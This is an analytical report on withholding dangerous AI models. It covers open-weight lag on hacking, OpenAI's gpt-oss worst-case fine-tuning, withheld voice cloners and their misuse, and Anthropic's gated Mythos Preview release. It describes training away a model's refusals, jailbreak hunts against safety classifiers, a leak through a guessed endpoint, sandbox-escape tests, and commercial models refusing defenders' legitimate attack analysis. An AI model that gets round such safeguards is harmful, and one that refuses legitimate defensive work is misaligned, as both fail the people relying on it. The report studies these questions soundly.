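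Restrictions have hindered defenders in at least one real case. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. As Commey acknowledges, this is one incident without a controlled comparison. The restrictions were also safeguards on released models, so the case supports the general worry that restrictions hinder defenders more than any claim about withholding.

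### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to observe. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

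Open-weight models are further behind on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months before it on the network attacks. In October, Barry reported on its successor, GLM-5.3, for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

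| Ability | Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

A model can be slightly behind in general ability but far behind in a dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. But it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), so the 93-day figure probably understates how far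 behind that model is at hacking.

If a developer withholds a model over its hacking ability, half a year or so is a reasonable first guess at how long it can keep that ability from becoming widely available. The guess is uncertain because these lags are measured from the public release of closed models, and a developer may have had an equally good model privately for some time. Withholding may also lengthen the lag, because rivals cannot train on the model's answers. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Other closed models can catch up much sooner, as those two did with each other, but their developers can still monitor users and block requests.

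Whether half a year is enough depends on how quickly defenders work. If attackers need six months on average (*a* = 2 in Commey's formula), then even with no end date on early access, defenders who average three months will finish first two-thirds of the time, and those who average a year will finish first a third of the time.

### OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was delaying an open-weight model to run more safety tests, since it could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. Unlike most companies that have held a model back, it also published a study that tried to measure marginal danger directly.

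*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained gpt-oss for misuse. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify the model but not build one like it from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they first made a version that almost never refused a harmful request, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a leading closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger threshold.

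The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally scored highest among the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss. The hacking version barely improved with training and stayed below o3. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained versions fell short of "High".

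The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, which a determined attacker could also have improved, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Other weaknesses could have made the tests understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and limited training data, and test scores do not reflect how cheap or convenient a model is to misuse. OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself, on a product it hoped to release. Even so, this is much better evidence than a list of possible harms, because outsiders could repeat much of the comparison once the weights were public.

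Comparing gpt-oss with o3 reveals less about marginal danger than comparing it with other open models. People could use o3 only through a service that OpenAI monitored, so an unmonitored model could add harm even if it were somewhat weaker. The comparison with o3 mainly showed that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's absolute threshold.

### "Others will build it anyway"

If only added harm counts, a developer can seemingly excuse any release by saying that someone else is about to publish the same thing. The gpt-oss case shows how this could go wrong even when developers are honest. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each publish a model 3% more capable than the best open model so far. Each can truthfully say that it added very little, but the last model is 34% more capable than the best open model at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should consider absolute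 as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's threshold is a check on absolute risk, provided the company does not raise it whenever a model gets close.

Shevlane and Dafoe go further and would have researchers entirely ignore the prospect that someone else will publish, and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would also have researchers ignore the argument that a publication adds only a little to what is already public. That seems too strict for model weights. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another protects hardly anyone, whatever rule the field adopts. A forecast that someone else will publish is different, because those people have not yet decided and may be watching what others do.

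Such forecasts can also be wrong for a while, as they were in 2019, when several groups that had replicated GPT-2 kept their copies private. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that in 2026 Moonshot deliberately weakened its own model's hacking ability, saying it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could meet this aim and still publish the most dangerous open model in the world. Even so, its decision shows that competitors do not always publish everything they can.

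The objection also treats "others" as a single group. A rival laboratory or a hostile state may soon have an equivalent model, but an amateur fraudster may get one only if someone publishes it. A developer who relies on the objection should therefore name the substitute, say who can use it and show that it does the dangerous task about as well. If the substitute does not exist yet, the developer also needs to explain why defenders would not benefit from the months before it arrives.

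## Voice cloning: tools withheld in 2023 and 2024 while others sold similar ones

When Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI withheld programs that copy a person's voice, smaller companies were already selling similar ones. There was little doubt about the danger, since criminals had been imitating voices over the telephone for years. These cases therefore show what withholding can achieve when the danger is real but the developer controls only a small part of the supply.

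### How a program copies a voice

Older speech programs learned a voice from many hours of clean studio recordings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, describe how Microsoft's VALL-E manages with three seconds:

1. A compression program, called a codec, turns the recording into numbers. It cuts each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight numbers, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 numbers. The first number in each slice matters most and carries much of what identifies the speaker. The other seven add finer detail.
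2. Another program converts the written text into a list of speech sounds.
3. VALL-E predicts which numbers should come next, much as GPT-2 predicts words. It treats the recording as the start of an utterance and carries on with the new text.
4. The codec turns the predicted numbers back into sound.

VALL-E learned to do this from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people. It doesn't need retraining for a new speaker, because the short recording supplies the voice. When the researchers hid the recording from the part of VALL-E that predicts the first number in each slice, the likeness to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236 on a scale from −1 to 1. VALL-E also copies whatever else is in the recording, such as an echo or an angry tone.

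The other systems work differently but also need a short recording and some text from the user. Meta trained Voicebox by blanking out stretches of speech and having it fill the gaps from the transcript and the surrounding sound (Le, Vyas and colleagues, *Voicebox*, 2023). OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that Voice Engine starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result sounds like the speaker.

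A well-funded start-up had the means to build such a system. Microsoft trained VALL-E on 16 graphics processors, using an existing collection of audiobooks and another developer's codec.

### Four systems kept back

| System | Recording needed | Quality claimed | Danger named | What the developer did | Condition for wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E, Microsoft, January 2023 | 3 seconds | Likeness rated 4.38 out of 5, against 4.5 for real speech | Fooling voice identification, impersonation | Research demonstration only | Proof that the speaker approves, and a detector |
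| Voicebox, Meta, June 2023 | 2 seconds | Fewer word errors than VALL-E (1.9% against 5.9%) and a closer likeness | "Misuse and unintended harm" | Kept model and code private | None stated |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI, March 2024 | 15 seconds | "Emotive and realistic voices" | Imitating people's voices, especially in an election year | Gated access | Proof that the speaker approves, and a list of forbidden voices |
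| VALL-E 2, Microsoft, June 2024 | 3 to 10 seconds in demonstrations | "Human parity" on two sets of recordings | Same as VALL-E | No product or public access planned | Same as VALL-E |

Microsoft named the dangers of both its systems but never quite said that these were its reason for withholding the systems. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes the VALL-E page as "for research demonstration purposes only". The press was less careful, with Live Science reporting in the headline of *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* that, according to scientists, VALL-E 2 was "too dangerous to release".

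Microsoft was also selling voice copying at the time. In *How do we gain access to VALL-E?*, a customer named Barton asked on the company's help forum which subscription to buy. A Microsoft employee replied that there was no waiting list and suggested a product called Custom Neural Voice. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* explains that this product was open only to approved customers. The person whose voice was being copied had to record a statement acknowledging the copy, and software checked that the same person was speaking in the training recordings. Microsoft evidently thought some voice copying was safe to sell with these controls, so it may have withheld VALL-E partly because the model was unfinished. Wang and colleagues reported that VALL-E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words and performed less well with accents.

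By 2024 that explanation was harder to believe. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that the new version could reliably read even sentences full of repeated phrases. They also claimed "human parity", meaning that its speech scored better than genuine recordings for accuracy, naturalness and likeness to the speaker. Genuine speech could score lower on likeness because people sound a little different each time they speak, and the test compared two different recordings of the same person, while the program imitated one particular clip. Chen and colleagues limit the claim to the two collections of recordings they tested, and warn that background noise or a poor sample makes the copy worse.

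Meta said it withheld Voicebox because it was dangerous, but The Independent pointed out that the company did not name any specific harm. Meta did build a program that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. The program would have been more useful if the public had Voicebox, since it was made to detect Voicebox's speech and fraudsters were using other tools.

OpenAI was much more specific. Its partners needed the speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI put a hidden watermark in the audio and monitored how partners used the system. It also asked society to prepare, most concretely by phasing out voice checks for access to bank accounts. It had spent months before the preview showing the technology to senior policymakers.

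### What anyone could already get

The VALL-E experiments happen to measure one of the substitutes. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used YourTTS, a voice-copying model whose weights were already public. They scored likeness with software designed to recognise speakers, and Meta later used the same kind of score for Voicebox:

| Speech | Likeness to the speaker |
|---|---|
| YourTTS (public) | 0.337 |
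| VALL-E (withheld) | 0.580 |
| Voicebox (withheld) | 0.681 |
| Genuine recordings | 0.754 |

When software scored how closely the cloned voices matched the real speakers, VALL-E closed 58% of the gap between the public model, YourTTS, and genuine speech, and Voicebox closed 82%. Banks that identify customers by voice rely on similar software, so this was a large advantage for the misuse Microsoft had named. Human listeners, of whom there were only six, rated VALL-E's likeness far above that of YourTTS on audiobook recordings (4.38 against 3.45 out of 5), but only slightly above it on a second collection with more varied accents (3.81 against 3.70). YourTTS had an unfair advantage on the second collection because it had trained on most of the speakers.

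Wang and colleagues did not include commercial products, which are the more important comparison. When Meta announced Voicebox, Gizmodo noted that people could already use tools from ElevenLabs and Speechify, but that these usually needed much more recorded speech. Code imitating Voicebox's design was online within three days of the announcement, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, but without trained weights it could not yet copy anyone's voice.

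When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine in March 2024, a number of start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public (Fortune, 2024). In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, Willison wrote that he already knew from his own experiments with ElevenLabs that a short clip was enough for a good copy, but he was surprised that OpenAI had made its preset voices from 15-second recordings. Voice Engine may still have been better or easier to use than its rivals, but OpenAI published no comparison, so readers can't judge from its announcement how much danger releasing it would have added.

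### The harm on record

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. Paul Carpenter, a magician who made the recording for a political consultant, told NBC News that he used ElevenLabs' software and that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. In February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. The FCC also fined the consultant, Steve Kramer, $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025.

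The New Hampshire call shows that a person with no special skill could commit the kind of misuse OpenAI feared even while Voice Engine, VALL-E and Voicebox were all unavailable. It is not evidence that cloned voices change elections. Kramer said he had arranged the call to draw attention to the danger, and investigators traced it quickly.

Private fraud is probably the larger problem, but it is harder to count. GZERO Media described criminals who send parents a message in what sounds like their child's voice, asking for money. The Federal Trade Commission says Americans reported losing $2.7 billion to impostor scams in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. These totals include scams that used emails, text messages or callers' own voices, so the share involving cloned voices could be small. Many victims never report a fraud, and some who do may not know the voice was artificial.

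Some of the companies selling these tools did little to stop misuse. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Customers typically just ticked a box, and the testers could clone a voice from a publicly available recording. Descript and Resemble AI made this harder. The large developers had withheld their tools from a market where several sellers lacked even the check that Microsoft used in Custom Neural Voice.

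### What became of the withheld tools

In 2025, more than a year after OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, BGR reported that only a short list of partners could use its cloning function. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a product called Custom Voices, though still only for "eligible customers". By September 2026, OpenAI was also offering custom voices with its new conversational model (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

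The safeguards on Custom Voices largely match what OpenAI had called for in 2024. A customer must supply a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase, and the system rejects a voice sample from anyone else. An organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. OpenAI's developer guide does not mention the list of forbidden voices that the company also wanted, although the system could check voices against such a list without customers knowing. Anyone with access to OpenAI's developer service can now create a voice from a written description, but the rules forbid asking for a named person's voice.

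Microsoft does not appear to have released VALL-E or VALL-E 2, but it sells successors that also clone voices. Microsoft says its Personal Voice service copies a speaker from 5 to 90 seconds of audio and works in more than 100 languages and regional varieties. Customers must apply for access, every speaker must record a consent statement, and Microsoft watermarks the results. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* describes a newer model that needs 5 to 60 seconds of audio and has similar restrictions. Meta apparently kept Voicebox private, but followed it six months later with another speech model, *Audiobox* (2023).

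Other large companies have entered the market. Google lists *Voice replication* among the features of its developer service. xAI's *Custom Voices* lets customers upload up to two minutes of speech and use the cloned voice immediately. Customers can have 30 voices free. The service is available throughout the United States except Illinois, which has a strict biometric data law. The instructions do not mention a consent recording, though the website where customers create the voice may require one.

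Microsoft also released weights, publishing VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. The speech model imitates voices from short recordings and can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Microsoft removed the code 11 days later because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the project's page (Microsoft, 2025). By then others had made copies. A version of the larger model was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, outside Microsoft's account, as *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*. Microsoft never fully withdrew the smaller model, which was still listed on its *VibeVoice* page in July 2026 with about 35,000 recent downloads.

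Open-weight models can therefore generate long, natural-sounding conversations, and people who run them on their own computers do not have to provide a consent phrase. VibeVoice's specifications do not show whether it matches the best commercial services at impersonation, because the length of speech and number of speakers a model can handle are poor measures of how closely it copies one person's voice.

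### How much difference withholding made

There is fairly strong evidence that withholding the tools did little to hinder organised crime. A fraud gang that could not get Voice Engine could pay a few dollars for another tool, and the New Hampshire call, made with a cheap tool, was convincing enough to cause a national scandal. OpenAI seemed to accept that the technology would spread regardless, writing that people needed to understand where voice cloning was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

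Nobody has directly measured how much misuse is prevented by withholding a voice-cloning tool. That would require knowing how many people would have misused the tool and how many of them used another one instead. If 1,000 people would have misused Voice Engine and 950 of them used a competitor's tool instead, withholding it stopped 50. If only 300 did, it stopped 700. The fraud statistics cannot distinguish these cases because they do not record which tool a criminal used or who gave up for lack of one.

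Defenders of the decision can reply that a free cloning button inside ChatGPT would have reached people who would never look for a specialist service. BGR's writer worried about ordinary users who might think it funny to clone a friend and make the copy say anything. This is the opportunistic misuse that mattered most in Commey's model. The VibeVoice episode gives the reply some support, since people misused the model within days although plenty of other tools were available. But Microsoft did not say how people had misused it, how many had done so, or whether they would otherwise have used another tool. The reply is plausible for pranks, harassment and bullying, but much less so for professional fraud.

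It also compares withholding only with an unrestricted release, but OpenAI could have offered cloning in 2024 with the consent check that it later adopted. Microsoft already used a similar check, so OpenAI did not need two years to develop one. Such a release would probably have caused less misuse than the products that only asked customers to tick a box, and more people could have benefited. One of OpenAI's partners, a hospital research institute, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young woman who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had made for a school project. Gated access allowed a few such uses, but patients whose clinics were not partners had to turn to another company.

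The other defence is that the delay gave banks time to stop identifying customers by voice. OpenAI did warn them, and a demonstration from a well-known company may have been more persuasive than one from a start-up. But in July 2025, 16 months after the preview, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, and said this terrified him. OpenAI widened access to Custom Voices five months later.

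The delay could also protect banks only from OpenAI's own tool. Banks had to prepare for the best voice cloner that thieves could get, and by 2024 several were on sale. The argument that withholding gives banks time is stronger for VALL-E in January 2023, when the public model in Microsoft's tests was far worse at imitating speakers, as measured by speaker-recognition software. If withholding a voice tool ever gave banks useful time, it was probably then, although Microsoft did not ask them to change anything and never clearly said that it was withholding VALL-E for their sake.

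## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: the decision, and what outside tests found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It said it would give the model only to organisations that look after important software. Nothing comparable seemed to be on sale, so withholding the model could give defenders time in a way that withholding a voice cloner could not. How much time depends on how far the model was ahead of others. Outside tests have since found much stronger evidence of a lead in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

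### The April claim and the terms of access

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three that the software's maintainers had since fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

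Finding these flaws was impressive, but they were not equally dangerous. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concede in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Most of the other flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic kept the details secret and published codes for checking some of them later.

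Carlini and colleagues expected language models to become a standard tool of defence eventually, as fuzzers did. Fuzzers are programs that bombard software with random input until something breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now use them routinely. Carlini and colleagues expected the transition to be difficult for language models, and thought attackers could gain more during it if developers released models carelessly. Anthropic therefore chose to give defenders a head start.

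The claim that matters most for marginal danger was that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a complete, working exploit. Spies and professional criminals can already build exploits, but a public model that did this on request would let many people without that skill build them too.

The launch partners and the 40-odd other organisations in Project Glasswing could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic monitored the partners' use but, according to its system card, did not block suspicious requests, because defenders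 need to do many of the same things as attackers. The main protection against misuse was therefore the vetting of partners.

Anthropic said that before releasing models of this class more widely, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous model in its Opus series.

### A leak on the first day

The vetting failed almost at once. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, said a small group had got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, apparently by guessing its web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. The group shares information about unreleased models in a private chat channel. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the guess drew on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group gave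 Bloomberg a live demonstration and still had access when Bloomberg's report appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems.

Bloomberg's report did not link the group to any cyberattacks. This is weak evidence that the model was safe, since a few enthusiasts who like trying unreleased models are hardly typical of the people Anthropic feared. The leak is better evidence about how well gated access works. If hobbyists could get in within a day, a foreign intelligence service might have got in too. But the group used the model on servers where Anthropic could still cut off their access.

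### From about 50 organisations to a public version

Anthropic widened access in several steps, with an interruption by the US government:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing | About 150 more, once they met its security requirements |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public, with safeguards (Fable 5); Glasswing partners, with hacking safeguards lifted (Mythos 5) |
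| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls | Nobody, for either new model |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | The public (Fable 5); some US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 21 August | Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside a security product | Business customers, who receive only its findings and suggested repairs |
| 6 October | Anthropic opened a verification programme with three levels of access | Security professionals who qualify |
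| November | Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations |

The organisations added on 2 June were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic had declined to name the added organisations.

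When Anthropic announced this expansion, it still knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for general release. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". The facts are unlikely to have changed so much in a week. Anthropic has since said that outside and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so this work must have been well under way on 2 June.

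The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic gave up on precision. On 2 June it had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but imprecise. Separate programs called classifiers check each request. If a request appears to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would also catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

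That is a reasonable way to meet the condition, but the episode shows that a condition does little to constrain a developer that decides for itself when the condition has been met. Anyone who planned around the 2 June statement would have expected a longer wait.

Outside testing provided some evidence for the safeguards. People offered rewards to break them spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Other outside teams had not found one either, although the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers.

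On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic now had to argue that the danger was smaller than it looked. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and said that recalling models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is the right kind of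 comparison for judging how much danger a model adds, although Anthropic ran it on its own product while losing sales. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

In August Anthropic widened access without having to trust every user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can scan their own code with a tool that uses Mythos 5 in the background. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot give the model instructions, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Defenders outside Project Glasswing had waited about four and a half months for this kind of help.

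Mythos Preview itself never went on general release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a now routine arrangement in which the public gets a model called Fable and vetted organisations get the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos.

### Turning flaws into working exploits

To break into a computer, an attacker needs a vulnerability and an exploit, which is a working way to abuse it. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later explained that the company had worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks.

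The best-known figure comes from a test on the web browser Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws that Firefox's makers then repaired. When Anthropic asked it to exploit them in the unrepaired version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. The system card describes the test as 250 trials, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate about 72%.

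This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the test used the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages without the sandbox that separates this code from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would also have to get through the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues do report one browser exploit that escaped this kind of barrier by combining four flaws, but they do not say how often the model could repeat this.

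Nearly all the successful trials also relied on the same two flaws, so the model had not built 181 different exploits. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. In all, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably.

Two harder tests, both led by university researchers, appeared in the following weeks. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the equivalent part of Google's Chrome browser, and leaves V8's internal sandbox switched on. ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in V8, Linux and other software. In both, the model receives information about a flaw and has to exploit it.

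| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 181 working exploits | Opus 4.6: 2 | No browser sandbox, and mostly the same two flaws |
| ExploitBench | Full success on 21 of 41 flaws | All other models in the same set-up: 0 | Full success is like controlling one browser tab, not the computer |
| ExploitGym | 157 of 898 flaws | Opus 4.6: 15 | Some standard defences switched off |

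One other model fully succeeded on two of the ExploitBench flaws, but only with its developer's own supporting software. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests. ExploitBench's researchers then checked the results of their test and the records of each attempt.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single score for each model and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

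If progress had stayed on trend, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's score around November 2026. The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap, so on this measure alone, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. The index also depends partly on tests the developers ran themselves. Even so, several different tests show a large jump, so a fault in one of them could not explain it.

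Although AISI's results are few, they matter because a government body ran the tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

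The other test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the office computers that came first.

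These networks were easier targets than most real ones. No staff or security software actively defended them, the model already had a way in, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself, but could not tell from the tests whether it would succeed against good defences. Other outside testers asked an early version to escape from a properly configured and updated sandbox, and it found no new way out.

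### Two versions with one name

Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe, even though it matched Mythos Preview on many tests. According to Epoch AI, many of them had in mind the early version given to outside testers, which was saved before training was complete and was indeed close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received on 7 April was considerably stronger.

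AISI later tested the newer version and reported the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Model | Company network | Industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, two models equally good at the company network would show a gap as large as 6 to 3 by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed the industrial network, which no other model had done. That result and those from ExploitBench and ExploitGym strengthen the case that it was better.

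The older tests added to the confusion because they had become too easy. Mythos Preview solved every challenge it tried on one of them, Cybench, and when two models both score close to the maximum, a test can't show whether one is much better. AISI had a similar problem estimating the length of tasks that models could complete. Before April, this length had been doubling about every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend, but AISI could not say how far because Mythos Preview completed even AISI's longest tasks every time.

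Because of the mix-up, AISI's first report, the main independent evidence available in April, covered a weaker model than the one Anthropic was giving to companies. This made Anthropic's claim look less well supported than it was. With a different danger, the mistake could have been serious, because a test of an early version can miss an ability that appears later in training.

### Finding the flaws in the first place

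Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April and 262% more in May than the average for 2025. At first, this looks like strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities.

But these organisations were also searching much harder. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Suppose a company used to find 10 serious flaws a month by spending $100,000 on scans with an older model. If it now spends $300,000 on scans with a new model and finds 30, its count has risen by 200% even though the new model is no better. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to run both models on the same code with the same budget.

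In one of Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and earlier models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and recorded the crashes each model caused. Mythos Preview caused 595 of the milder kinds, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also took complete control of ten programs, which the earlier models never did.

The same number of runs costs more with Mythos Preview, however. Its listed price per token was about five times that of Anthropic's Opus models, so a customer with a fixed budget could have run an Opus model several times as often. Those extra runs might have produced many of the same milder crashes, though probably not the ten takeovers.

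Anthropic never said that older models were bad at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and they thought companies new to such tools could find hundreds with models already on sale. They had no commercial reason to play down Mythos Preview, so their report is good evidence that finding flaws had become fairly easy before that model arrived.

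Partners' accounts are favourable but inconclusive. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, but said the model had not discovered new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but its praise covered OpenAI's models as well.

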